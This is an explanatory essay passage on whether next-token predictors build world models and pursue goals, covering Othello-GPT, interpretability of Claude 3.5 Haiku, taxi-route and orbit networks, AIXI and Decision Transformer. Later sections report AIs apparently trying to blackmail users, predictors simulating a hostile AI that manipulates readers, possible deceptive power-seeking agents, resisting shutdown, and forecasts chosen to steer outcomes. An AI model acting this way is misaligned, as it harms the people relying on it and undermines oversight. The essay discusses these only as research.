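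Letting a system choose its own representation creates a problem that log loss doesn't have. If the encoders gave every scene the same list of numbers, the loss would be zero but the system would have learned nothing. Designers have to add something to prevent this collapse, and they can't be sure that the encoder will keep the details that matter later. Discarding detail is riskier in text, where a single word such as "not" can reverse the meaning of a page, and it helps less because the writer has already left out most of the irrelevant detail. LeCun's argument is therefore more persuasive for video and robotics than for language, although Wyatt and colleagues list a 2025 attempt to apply the idea to language models.

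JEPA still learns by predicting, so its success would count against predicting tokens and pixels, not against prediction as a way to build intelligence. LeCun also wants a component that acts and learns from the consequences, which is a larger departure from training on a fixed body of text.

By 2026 the evidence for world models, which let a system try out actions in advance, came mostly from robotics. According to the publication Transformer, a robot running Meta's V-JEPA 2 moved objects it had never seen before when told to. Systems that planned this way were still limited to fairly short and specific tasks. AMI Labs, the company LeCun started after leaving Meta, had raised over a billion dollars without any plans for revenue. Oliver Cameron, who runs Odyssey, which also builds world models, compared today's general-purpose ones to GPT-2, the language model OpenAI released in 2019. He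 and his competitors need much more data, ideally first-person video of people doing ordinary things. Such video is far scarcer than text, and some startups now pay people to wear cameras on their foreheads while they cook and do the laundry.

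## What forms inside a network trained to predict?

Companies that build world models on purpose are betting that training on text won't produce good enough ones. The linguists Bender and Koller (2020) went further in *Climbing towards NLU*, arguing that a system that learns only from text cannot learn what the text means. They define meaning as the relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate with them, which lies outside language. Understanding someone requires getting from the expression to the intention, but training text contains only the expressions.

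### The octopus

In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. An octopus that is good at finding statistical patterns taps the cable. It has never seen anything on land, but it learns to predict B's replies very accurately. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

The octopus handles small talk well. When A describes a coconut catapult she has invented, it replies "Cool idea, great job!", because B often answered similar messages that way. Then a bear attacks A, and she asks how to turn a couple of sticks into a weapon. The octopus doesn't know what bears or sticks are, so it cannot help.

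If the argument is right, a system that has learned only from text will do well on familiar exchanges and fail when a new situation requires knowledge of what the words refer to. The argument's implications for the inside of a network are less definite, but many sceptics expect to find only "surface statistics", a long list of correlations between words with nothing that represents the situation the words describe.

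Bender and Koller tried the bear emergency on GPT-2, which produced "You're not going to get away with this!" Today's chatbots give sensible advice, but that is weak evidence against the argument, because their training text includes a great deal about bears and sticks, whereas the octopus had overheard only two people. Researchers can run a cleaner test by training a network from scratch on a small artificial world in which they know every rule and fact.

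### Othello-GPT

Othello is a two-player game on a board of 64 squares. Each move places a disc and flips any opposing discs that it traps in a line between two of the player's own. A disc's colour therefore depends on the whole history of the game, not only on who placed it.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. The network received each game as a list of squares, without the board or the rules, and nothing in its 60 tokens indicated that C4 is next to C5. After training, its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To rule out memorisation, the researchers trained another network on data that left out every game starting with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, which removed a quarter of all possible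 games. Its error rate was still 0.02%.

They then used probes to look for the board inside the network. A probe is a small classifier trained to recover some fact from a network's activations, the numbers the network computes on the way to a prediction. Here the fact was whether a given square was empty, black or white. The best probe misclassified about 1.7% of squares, compared with about a quarter for the same kind of probe on an untrained network.

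A probe can find information that the network never uses, so Li and colleagues also edited the activations. They chose a board B′ that differed from the real one by a single square, and repeatedly adjusted the activations x so that the probe p would report B′:

x′ = x − α × ∂L(p(x), B′)/∂x,

where L is the probe's log loss and α is the size of each adjustment. If the network used its internal board, it should now predict moves that were legal on B′. In 1,000 test positions, the average number of mistakes in its set of legal moves was 0.12, compared with 2.68 if the edit had made no difference. In another 1,000 cases the edited board could never occur in a real game, and the average was 0.06. Those cases are the better evidence, since no training game could have supplied a correlation to fall back on.

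The successful probes were nonlinear, and *Agentic Large Language Models* raises the possibility that such a probe works out the board itself instead of reading it from the network. A linear probe, which can only add up weighted activations, got at least 20% of the squares wrong. Neel Nanda and colleagues resolved this doubt in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023). They found that the network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, rather than whether it is black or white. Linear probes for "mine" and "theirs" recovered the board easily.

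*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) rechecked this and found that a linear probe was 99% accurate. It also measured how much of the board one could get right by remembering where players had moved and ignoring the flips. The probe closed 92% of the gap between that baseline and a perfect score, so the network must compute the flips. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game and concluded that all had learned the layout of the board.

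*MetaOthello* (2026) describes the field's working definition of a world model as an internal representation from which one can reconstruct the hidden state of whatever produces the data. Othello-GPT therefore has a world model in this sense. Roboticists usually mean something stronger, a simulator that can try out moves in advance. The AI researcher Andrew Ng cited Othello-GPT as evidence that language models build world models and, in a qualified sense, understand. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) accepts that the network acquired a representation of the board and uses it to predict, but distinguishes this from the ability to form a new representation after training, which the experiments did not test.

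Bender and Koller could accept all of these results. The network's board has the structure of a real one, but the network could not pick out an Othello disc from a pile of coins. The experiments refute the claim that prediction can teach only surface statistics, but they do not weaken the claim about reference. How much reference matters depends on the task. To advise A about the bear, the octopus needs to know how sticks, string and bears affect one another, and text could convey that structure, but the octopus would need to recognise a stick if it had to pick up the right one.

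### Rhymes, sums and line breaks

A board game is much simpler than the world that people write about. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. They built an approximate copy of it out of "features", components that tend to become active for one recognisable concept, and traced how the features affect one another. They then tested their conclusions by suppressing or adding features in the original model.

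In one test, researchers gave the model the first line of a rhyming couplet, about a man who sees a carrot and has to "grab it". It completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the end of the first line, before the model began the second. They also influenced the words leading up to the end of the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model stopped using "like" to lead up to it and wrote towards "habit" instead. In 25 other poems, they added a feature for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended the next line with that word 70% of the time.

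This is planning a few words ahead. One of the researchers gave an even smaller example, which a commenter quoted under *tracing the thoughts of a large language model*. A model that begins the answer "An astronomer" with "An" instead of "A" must already have settled on a word that starts with a vowel. Log loss rewards looking ahead whenever an earlier word depends on a later one.

The same study traced how the model adds 36 and 59. One set of features estimated that the answer was near 92, while another computed the last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. Together they gave 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the school method of carrying the 1, which is how people explain addition in its training text.

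The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active in places that don't look like arithmetic. One was a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Volume n appeared in the year 1959 + n, so the model had to add 1959 and 36 to predict the date, 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The model is using one procedure in contexts that share almost no words, which a list of the words that tend to follow each other would not do.

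Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they chose their examples from the successes. They found planned words in only about half of the poems. The Haiku model had also been through post-training, so the study cannot establish that it learned to plan rhymes from prediction alone.

Post-training is a less likely explanation for how the model breaks lines. Many documents have a fixed line width, and to predict where a line will end, a model has to count characters, although its input consists of tokens. Even a language model with 70 million parameters learns to do this. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) found that Haiku represents the number of characters in the line so far as a position along a curve that twists through six dimensions of its activations. Ten features cover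 overlapping stretches of the curve, much as place cells in a mouse's brain respond to different parts of its surroundings.

The model represents the line width on a similar curve. Some of its attention heads, the parts that move information between tokens, rotate one curve against the other so that the two match when a certain number of characters remain. The model then compares the remaining space with the length of the word it is about to write. Replacing the activations for one count with those for another changed where the model broke the line. Erasing the six dimensions greatly increased its loss on line breaks but hardly changed its loss on other tokens. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* repeated the set-up with openly available models and also found features that each respond to a limited range of positions.

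### Does the objective describe the thoughts?

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, uses the line-break result to argue that calling a model "just a next-token predictor" confuses how it was made with what it does. No one would expect a model to rotate curves in six dimensions just from knowing that it predicts tokens.

Alexander compares how human minds and AI models are made at two levels: an outer process that produces a learner, and an inner process by which it learns. In humans, the outer process is evolution, which optimised the genome for survival and reproduction. A genome is too small to contain everything a person needs to know, such as the words of their language or their mother's face, so evolution produced a brain that learns. According to the theory of predictive coding, the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and adjusts its connections when it is wrong. A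 brain that has to predict what it will see and hear when it meets a tiger does better if it knows that tigers pounce. AI companies take the place of evolution, and next-token prediction takes the place of sensory prediction. Alexander concedes that his better-known comparison, between predicting tokens and reproducing, is "slightly off" because it matches the inner level in AI with the outer level in humans.

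The analogy is strong as a reply to people who infer a model's inner workings from its objective. Othello-GPT's loss depended only on moves, yet the network formed an internal representation of the board. This reply would hold even if predictive coding were wrong about the brain, because the comparison with reproduction independently supports the same point.

The analogy is a weaker reason to expect people and AIs to think alike. Alexander says that above the level of strange geometry, both do "good, normal thinking", such as carrying the one. But Haiku didn't carry the one when it added 36 and 59. People may also use shortcuts they can't describe, but we can't tell from the analogy whether they are the same ones Haiku uses.

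The two learning processes also differ in ways that could matter. Children can experiment and learn things that nobody writes down, whereas a network in pre-training has only its fixed text. Hunger, pain and reward also shape what a brain learns, even if it learns mostly by predicting. Alexander himself calls the match between predictive coding and next-token prediction close but not exact.

His argument also leaves open how good the resulting world model is, because a training objective that doesn't determine a network's internal representations doesn't guarantee that they are accurate.

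### Taxi routes and the map of Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) showed in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* how a network can predict very well with almost no model of what it is predicting. They imagined a version of Connect Four with seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which play continues until the grid is full. A program that ignores the grid and picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

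They proved that a network whose predictions are exactly right about what is legal after every possible history has recovered the world's rules completely. The Connect Four example shows that this guarantee disappears if the predictions are only nearly right. They therefore proposed two tests that look further ahead than one token:

- **Compression:** if two histories lead to the same state, the network should allow the same continuations after both.
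- **Distinction:** if two histories lead to different states, the network should allow the continuations that are possible from one and not the other.

They tried these tests on transformers trained on routes through Manhattan, which they represented as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 one-way links. Each training sequence gave a starting point, a destination and a list of directions such as "N" or "SW". One network learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes after random changes to the street lengths, and a third from random walks. All three almost always predicted a legal turn. On new pairs of places, the first network found the shortest route 97% of the time.

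But the networks did poorly on the tests. Two routes to the same intersection, with the same destination ahead, should allow the same onward journeys. On the compression test, which checks this, the random-walk network scored 0.50 out of 1 and the others scored 0.10 or less. Vafa and colleagues also drew the street map implied by the random-walk network's routes. It contained streets pointing in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. To check whether a few mistakes could explain this, they added random errors to correct routes at the same rate as the network's errors. The resulting map was much closer to the real one.

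The poor scores coincided with poor performance when conditions changed. When the researchers replaced 1% of the shortest-route network's turns with random legal ones, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%. The random-walk network still produced valid routes 74% of the time when 75% of its turns were replaced in the same way.

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the activations of the same networks and found that the random-walk network did contain an accurate map. They could read the taxi's current intersection from the network's activations with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. They also "teleported" the taxi by replacing the code for its current intersection with the code for one next to the destination. In 93% of 200 cases, the network then chose the correct turn for the new position, which it never did without the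 edit. A separate part of its activations worked as a compass that pointed towards the destination.

According to Beckmann and colleagues, this network made mistakes because it lost track of the taxi's position. It packs thousands of intersections into about 250 dimensions, so their codes overlap. Test destinations were typically 32 moves from the start, compared with 9 in training. The signal for the current position sometimes became too weak to stand out, especially when the taxi had already made many moves and was still far from its destination. When the researchers strengthened that signal, the share of rides without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and success on a test with forced detours rose from 63% to 72%. This supports their explanation, although more than a quarter of the detour rides still failed.

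The other two networks are a different matter:

| Training routes | Legal next turns | Compression score | Intersections readable inside | Success with forced detours |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Shortest | about 100% | 0.10 | 12.7% | 0.0% |
| Shortest, with altered street lengths | about 100% | 0.05 | 17.1% | 0.2% |
| Random walks | about 100% | 0.50 | 99.6% | 63.1% |

The first two columns come from Vafa and colleagues and the last two from Beckmann and colleagues. Both groups agree that the networks trained on efficient routes had poor maps. All three networks had the same training objective, and the second and third were the same size, though the third had nearly three times as much data. The kind of route probably mattered most. A network trained only on efficient trips can predict them without learning about the streets that efficient drivers avoid.

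Othello fits this pattern. In the 2024 tests, the network trained on random games scored well on compression and distinction, but one trained on championship games scored badly. Language models may have the same problem, since people write text for a purpose, much as champions choose moves. But text on the internet is far more varied than a collection of championship games, and it includes many accounts of what happens when things go wrong.

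### Orbits and Newton's law

Yudkowsky and Soares conceded that networks trained on orbits had failed to apply Newton's mechanics. In the main experiment on this, reported in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict each planet's next position. Its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

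To find out whether the network had learned about gravity, the researchers trained it further on a small number of examples that gave the force on a planet. A network that already represented masses and distances should need few examples to learn Newton's law, F ∝ m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. But the forces it predicted were badly wrong. The researchers then searched for the formula that best described its predictions in five samples of solar systems, and got a different formula each time. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance at all. The test was fair, because a simpler learner that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law from every sample.

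Vafa and colleagues suspect that networks keep only the distinctions that help them predict what comes next. When they trained Othello networks further to write out the whole board, the boards were often wrong but still allowed the same legal moves as the real ones. A probe may therefore find an accurate board in a network that doesn't use it when learning something new. Beckmann and colleagues found that the random-walk taxi network similarly gives similar codes to intersections with the same legal turns. That network also had an accurate map, and the similar codes even helped it, because it could still make a legal turn when it confused two such intersections.

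*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced the orbit network's failure partly to its tokens. The 2025 study had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token, so the network had to learn which bins were close together. It never fully did, and without accurate distances it could not represent a force that depends on distance. Liu and colleagues gave their networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added a little noise during training to make them more tolerant of their own errors.

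What the networks then learned depended on how much of the orbit they could see. With 100 past positions, they represented the dimensions of the planet's ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). This is the geometrical description that Johannes Kepler gave decades before Newton explained it. With only two past positions, the result was reversed, and the networks represented the force with an R² of about 0.999. A short calculation shows why. Over a small time step Δt, the next position is approximately

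r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t) × Δt²,

where a(t) is the acceleration due to gravity. Two positions are too few to fit an ellipse by eye, so to speak, but they are enough to predict the next one if the network computes the acceleration.

These results show that a transformer can represent Newtonian forces, but they are only limited evidence that next-token prediction would discover them. The successful networks output coordinates instead of token probabilities, and the researchers chose to show them two positions because they already knew Newton's law. Networks that saw more of the orbit predicted it better, so training for accuracy alone would favour Kepler's ellipses. These describe the orbit of an undisturbed planet well, but not the path of a spacecraft that fires its engine.

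Prediction can therefore produce a world model, but good predictions do not show that a complete one has formed. To find out, researchers have to look inside the network or test it on a problem that a partial model would get wrong, such as a detour or an unfamiliar force.

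## Can a system that only predicts pursue goals?

The researchers gave the taxi networks a destination at the start of every route. Even a perfect map of Manhattan would not have supplied one. Some critics think that general intelligence includes having goals and acting on them, and that any system that only predicts what comes next does neither.

### Sutton's objection

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning and a winner of the 2024 Turing Award, disputed that language models have goals in a 2025 interview that Patel published as *Richard Sutton*. Sutton likes the computer scientist John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. Patel suggested that a language model does have a goal, which is to predict the next token. Sutton answered, "That's not a goal. It doesn't change the world." His reason was that a system that predicts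 incoming tokens has no influence on them.

Sutton also argued that a language model gets no signal when it is wrong. A reinforcement learning agent acts and then receives a reward, which defines the right action. A language model learns what a person did in some situation, with the implication that it should do the same. If a user's reply is unexpected, the model does not change. He concluded that these models can predict what a person would say, but not what will happen.

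The claim about being wrong is too broad. Training corrects the network at every position using the actual next token, and much of the text records what happened, such as a patient's ammonia level. A base model also assigns probabilities to the user's next message, so anyone can measure its loss on what the user typed. When Patel pointed out that a model can guess a user's reply, Sutton said this was no prediction "in the substantive sense", because the model will not adjust when the guess fails. That objection applies to models with fixed weights, and developers choose whether to keep the weights fixed.

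His point about influence is sound for a pure predictor. The training text is fixed, so the network can lower its loss by predicting the text better but not by influencing it. When the model later generates text, the software draws each token from the predicted probabilities, and each token drawn is an action by the system. Training on prediction alone does not evaluate such actions by their results.

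Later training can give a predictor goals. Patel mentioned the models that had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad and seemed to have the goal of getting problems right. Sutton agreed that a model can have the goal of finding a mathematical proof, but he thought the physical world was different because a system has to learn the consequences of its actions there. He still rejected the idea that imitating people gives a model a good starting point for learning from experience. His concession about mathematics makes that position harder to maintain, since those models began as predictors.

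*On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* accepts that Sutton's preferred design, which learns continually from the real world, might be a better approach to AI, but objects that his use of words does not match common usage. Sutton has also given a milder verdict on language models, putting them at roughly a quarter of intelligence, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. He and Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn from their own experience. Even under McCarthy's definition, a predictor might do much of the computation needed to achieve a goal that came from somewhere else.

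### An oracle that only answers

Chen, Belkin and colleagues, who argued in *Nature* that AI already has human-level intelligence, accepted that language models do not form independent goals or start work unprompted, but denied that this matters. They compared the models to the Oracle of Delphi, understood as a system that gives accurate answers only when asked.

Philosophers commenting on Daily Nous thought this was argued too hastily. Will Conner described a plausible view on which a generally intelligent system must be able to form new goals in novel situations and pursue them adaptively. The *Nature* article added that humans happen to combine intelligence with autonomy, and that autonomy matters for moral responsibility, but Conner replied that neither point gives someone who holds this view a reason to drop it. Daniel Story noticed that the article defines general intelligence by the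 cognitive tasks humans can do, but then treats it as bias to count the tasks that involve moving a body. The same objection applies to goals, since deciding what to work on is also a cognitive task humans can do.

The oracle shows that a system can be intelligent without autonomy. Whether it can be *generally* intelligent depends on what forming goals involves. Suppose the owner of a failing shop asks an oracle what to do, follows the advice, reports the result and asks again. To answer well, the oracle has to propose intermediate goals and replace them when they fail, which is most of what Conner's view requires. The oracle cannot start the exchange, but a timer could do so by sending the question every morning. The oracle also did not decide that the shop was worth saving. If general intelligence requires a system to choose its own final ends, the oracle doesn't qualify. Neither does AIXI,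 the best-known mathematical ideal of an intelligent agent, because it maximizes a reward it did not choose.

### A perfect predictor joined to a search

That ideal is AIXI, which Hutter (2003) describes in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*. It works in cycles. In cycle k the agent takes an action yₖ, and the environment returns a perception xₖ, which includes a reward rₖ. AIXI chooses

yₖ = arg max over yₖ of Σ(xₖ) max(yₖ₊₁) Σ(xₖ₊₁) … max(yₘ) Σ(xₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] × ξ(xₖ … xₘ | history, yₖ … yₘ),

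where m is the last cycle it considers. The formula is easiest to read from the right:

- ξ is the prediction. It gives the probability of a series of perceptions if the agent takes a given series of actions. AIXI finds it by Solomonoff's method with actions added, so a program of ℓ bits that fits the history gets the weight 2^(−ℓ).
- The bracket is the total reward in that possible future.
- Each Σ averages over what the environment might do, and each "max" picks the best action at that point.

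Suppose only two programs fit the history, one 10 bits long and the other 12. The shorter one gets four times the weight, so their probabilities are 80% and 20%. The left lever gives a reward of 10 under the shorter program and nothing under the longer one, while the right lever gives 7 under both. The left lever's average reward is 8, so AIXI pulls it. An agent built to minimize reward would use the same probabilities but pull the right lever, so the predictions alone don't favor either lever.

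The search adds a lot of computation. With ten possible actions, ten possible perceptions and 20 cycles, there are 100²⁰ = 10⁴⁰ futures to compare. AIXI is incomputable, and even Hutter's version that limits programs' length and running time needs computing time that doubles with each extra bit of program length allowed.

Good prediction also guarantees less for an agent than for a predictor. The total excess loss of Solomonoff's predictor is bounded, however long the text. Hutter uses a pair of imaginary worlds to show that agents have no comparable guarantee. In one world, choosing 1 on the first move brings a reward in every cycle, while choosing 0 means the agent never gets one. In the other, the outcomes are swapped. The agent can't tell which world it is in before it moves, so no single agent can do well in both. An agent that chose wrongly could predict every later perception perfectly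 and still never receive a reward.

AIXI does not choose its own goals either. Its rewards come from outside, and Hutter expected people to supply them in order to dictate what counts as good.

Developers turn language models into agents using methods that need less computation than AIXI's search. *On the future of language models* divides these methods into two kinds: scaffolding, or software that runs the model in a loop and connects it to tools, and fine-tuning, or further training on a task. The essay considers scaffolded agents much safer because people can read what passes between the steps. It also acknowledges that relying on them is open to doubt because of Sutton's "bitter lesson", that systems that learn from experience with more computation have repeatedly outperformed systems built on human knowledge.

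### Asking for the actions that precede success

There is also a way to get goal-directed behaviour from a predictor without any search over actions. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, trained a transformer on records of games and other tasks. Each record was a sequence of the form

R₁, s₁, a₁, R₂, s₂, a₂, …,

where s is the situation, a is the action taken, and R is the total reward still to come in that record. The network learned to predict the actions. To use it, the researchers wrote in the total they wanted and let the network predict which action came next. After each action they subtracted the reward it had earned from the target.

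In their simplest example, the records were random walks on a small graph, with a penalty of 1 for every step before the goal. No expert had shown the network a good route, but some walks had reached the goal quickly by chance. When the researchers asked for the highest possible total score, the network produced shortest paths.

They also trained it on 1% of an AI system's recorded play on Atari video games. In the scores below, 0 is random play and 100 is a professional player. The copying network had the same design but received no target, and CQL is a standard reinforcement learning method.

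| Game | Copying only | Decision Transformer | CQL |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Breakout | 139 | 268 | 211 |
| Qbert | 17 | 15 | 104 |
| Pong | 85 | 106 | 112 |
| Seaquest | 2.1 | 2.5 | 1.7 |

Asking Decision Transformer for a high score helped a great deal in Breakout, although the scores varied widely between runs. It hardly helped in Qbert or Seaquest. On some simulated walking robots, a network trained to imitate only the best-scoring tenth of the data did about as well as Decision Transformer, so much of the gain there may come from picking out the better examples.

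The target changes the odds of each action just as the heading "White wins" changed the odds of each chess move, and it has the same weakness. A good result is evidence of a good action, but it can also be evidence of luck. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, give an example with three actions, each taken in a third of the records. The safe action always pays 1. One of the two gambles pays 1 half the time but loses so much otherwise that its average is −2.5. The other gamble never pays exactly 1. Among the records that end with a reward of 1, two-thirds therefore took the safe action and one-third took the gamble. A perfect predictor asked for a reward of 1 copies those proportions and earns on average

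2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2.5) = −0.17,

when it could have had 1 every time. More data would not help, because the prediction is already correct.

The failure came from using the predictor to find actions that precede success instead of actions that produce it. The same predictor could be used to predict the reward that follows each action. It would predict 1 for the safe choice and −2.5 for the gamble, and a one-line program could pick the action with the larger number. This is a simple version of AIXI's procedure.

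Paster and colleagues fixed the method by grouping the records by what the player did rather than how lucky it was, then asking for a high group average. This raised the score on the gambling task from about zero to the maximum of 1. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports a 2022 proof that the original method finds the best actions only under restrictive conditions, including an environment with almost no randomness and data that cover expert behaviour.

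People can prompt a language model for success in the same way. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem" (alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend). GPT-3.5 began by explaining that no single solution exists. When the title also presented the document as a technical report from ARC, a research group, the continuation announced a full solution but did not contain one. As with the prompt about a cure for Alzheimer's disease, few texts that claim to contain the answer actually contain it.

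### The rule and the characters

If a predictor can produce goal-directed behaviour on request, whose goals are they? In 2022, janus, a pseudonymous writer on AI, proposed that a language model is a simulator, a rule for how text continues, and that the people and machines in the text are characters it simulates. On this view, the characters can have goals even if the rule has none.

janus compares the rule to the laws of physics. When a student fails an exam, nobody blames physics for not knowing the material, although physics governed every movement of the pen. Similarly, a model that writes a villain's plan and then the villain's defeat has not changed sides. It gives each continuation the probability that the story so far supports. Hubinger and colleagues endorse a related claim of janus's, the "prediction orthogonality thesis", by which a predictor can simulate characters with any goals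 at all.

janus objects to describing the model as an agent whose only goal is to predict well, since such an agent should try to make its task easier, perhaps by writing predictable text, and should resist being switched off. Pre-training gives a network no incentive to do either, because the network generates no text during pre-training and so never benefits from the consequences of its output.

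A pure predictor therefore need not have goals. But this follows from the objective, which does not determine what a particular network learns. Hubinger and colleagues list other possibilities for a trained language model, from a loose collection of rules of thumb to a deceptive agent seeking power. They warn that if we know only that a model was trained to predict, its behaviour in new situations could be anything. They think a pure predictor is relatively likely, because prediction is such a simple objective to learn.

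Whether a system pursues goals or only imitates someone who does may make little practical difference to the people its output affects. A commenter on Daily Nous asked whether AIs that had apparently tried to blackmail their users were showing agency. Another replied that a chatbot that writes "Free me!" is only producing text like its training data. That may correctly describe how the chatbot works, but if software sends the emails that a simulated blackmailer writes, the victim still receives a real threat.

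Hubinger and colleagues worry most about predictors that simulate other AI systems. They asked GPT-3.5 to continue an article about the future of AI, and the continuation ended by crediting the article to "an AI writer". As AI improves, a request for excellent work makes a predictor more likely to simulate an AI author. A brilliant chess game probably came from two great human players in 1990, but from a computer by 2022. Similarly, if a predictor were asked for a complete solution to alignment, the most likely author might be a hostile AI trying to manipulate the reader. The predictor would then output its prediction of what that AI would write. Even a model of ordinary ability would be a bad adviser if it did its best to imitate a hostile superintelligence, just as a person of ordinary intelligence would be.

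Their main remedy is to ask the model for human work from circumstances where powerful AI is unlikely to exist. They also advise against asking for better work than the model can produce, since this makes the model more likely to predict an AI author without improving the result.

### Predictions that change what they predict

Sutton's remark that predicting tokens does not influence them is true of training text, but not once people read the predictions and act on them. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a model that forecasts share prices for investors, who sell when it predicts a fall and so cause the price to fall.

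Suppose a widely trusted model publishes the probability that a bank will fail this week. If it publishes 2%, customers leave their money where it is, and the bank has a 2% chance of failing. If it publishes 99%, they rush to withdraw, and the chance becomes 99%. Both forecasts are correct. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) calls such a forecast a fixed point, meaning that it equals what the forecaster believes given that the forecast has been made.

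The forecast that ruins the bank is also the more accurate of the two. Its average log loss is 0.08 bits, against 0.14 bits for the forecast of 2%, because a near-certain collapse is easier to predict than a probable survival. A system that chose its forecasts to minimise expected loss would therefore forecast 99% and ruin the bank. Hubinger and colleagues make the same point on a larger scale, observing that living people are harder to predict than dead ones.

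Such a system could also lower its loss by publishing a forecast it knew to be wrong. Suppose a high forecast for a new film attracts viewers, so that the true chance of a profit is f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p, where p is the published forecast. The only honest forecast is 60%, with an average loss of 0.97 bits. A forecast of 80% raises the true chance to just 70%, so it is wrong, but its average loss is only 0.92 bits. Log loss is guaranteed to reward honesty only when the forecast doesn't affect the outcome.

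A pure predictor has no training incentive to steer events through its predictions, since they never affected the text it learned from. Hubinger and colleagues point out that training also contains no case in which a prediction should have affected the outcome and didn't, so nothing penalises steering. How the model behaves once people start to rely on it therefore depends on how it generalises. Developers could create the incentive by rewarding a model for how its published forecasts turned out. Even a model with no tendency to steer has to publish some number for the bank, and that number will affect what the customers do.

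One possible fix is to ask the model what would happen if nobody read its answer. Hubinger and colleagues describe a version in which people promise to ignore the forecast whenever a random number generator gives a particular result, and then ask the model to predict that case. They are pessimistic about this because the model might predict that someone has tampered with the generator, or that other AI systems will anticipate its forecast and act on it. They also consider restricting the model to questions about the past, and training a predictor that ignores its own influence, but they don't know how to train such a predictor reliably. They conclude that the simulated world probably must not contain any powerful AI.

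*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) later proposed a different scoring method, in which predictors compete in a zero-sum game. If each predictor earns only the difference between its own score and its rival's, neither gains by making the world easier for both to predict. Two predictors would tie whether they both gave the bank a 2% chance of failing or both gave it 99%. This scoring would no longer favour the collapse, but it would not favour the bank's survival either.

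## Do the AI proofs and factored keys of 2026 come from next-token prediction?

In 2026 AI systems helped engineers factor record RSA numbers, and they proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Broken keys and solved conjectures were the standard examples of what a good enough predictor could do, but these results do not directly confirm that argument because no pure predictor produced them. The systems started out as next-token predictors, and their developers then trained them in other ways and connected them to other software. Expert mathematicians also guided some of the work.

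### What developers add to prediction

Post-training usually begins with examples of good answers, followed by reinforcement learning, much of it on problems whose answers a program can check. The program may compare a number with the known result, run tests on the model's code, or verify a formal proof.

In one common method, the model writes several answers to the same problem, say 16, each with its own chain of thought. Answer i earns a reward rᵢ of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. Training then moves the network's parameters in the direction

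Σᵢ (rᵢ − r̄) × ∇ log P(answerᵢ),

where r̄ is the group's average reward and ∇ log P(answerᵢ) is the direction that raises the log probability of answer i fastest. Pre-training takes the same kind of step, since raising the log probability of a text lowers its log loss. The model therefore gets better at predicting its own correct answers and worse at predicting its own wrong ones. The difference lies in where the text comes from. The model writes it and a checker decides which of it to imitate.

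If all 16 answers are wrong, every term in the sum is zero and the model learns nothing. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 15% chance of at least one success in a group of 16, but one that solves it once in a million attempts would need about 62,500 groups, on average, to succeed once. So the method works only on problems the model can already solve sometimes, and at the start of this training that ability has to come from prediction.

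A verdict of right or wrong also carries at most one bit of information, so ten million verdicts carry at most 1.25 megabytes, far less than the text used in pre-training. But with enough computation, a small signal can produce a great deal of skill. DeepMind's AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at chess and Go from the rules and the results of games against itself, without seeing any human games. Reinforcement learning can therefore create abilities in some settings, but whether it does so in language models is disputed.

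Developers also give the finished model tools and run it as an agent. Several agents can split a job or try different approaches at the same time, and much of the work happens in a compiler, a proof checker or a cluster of processors.

### Does reinforcement learning create abilities or bring them out?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, compared base models with versions of the same models after reinforcement learning on checkable answers. They counted a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts was correct. If a model has probability p of solving a problem in one attempt, its chance of solving it within k attempts is

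pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

The average over a benchmark measures how reliable the model is when k = 1, and how many of the problems it can solve at all when k is large.

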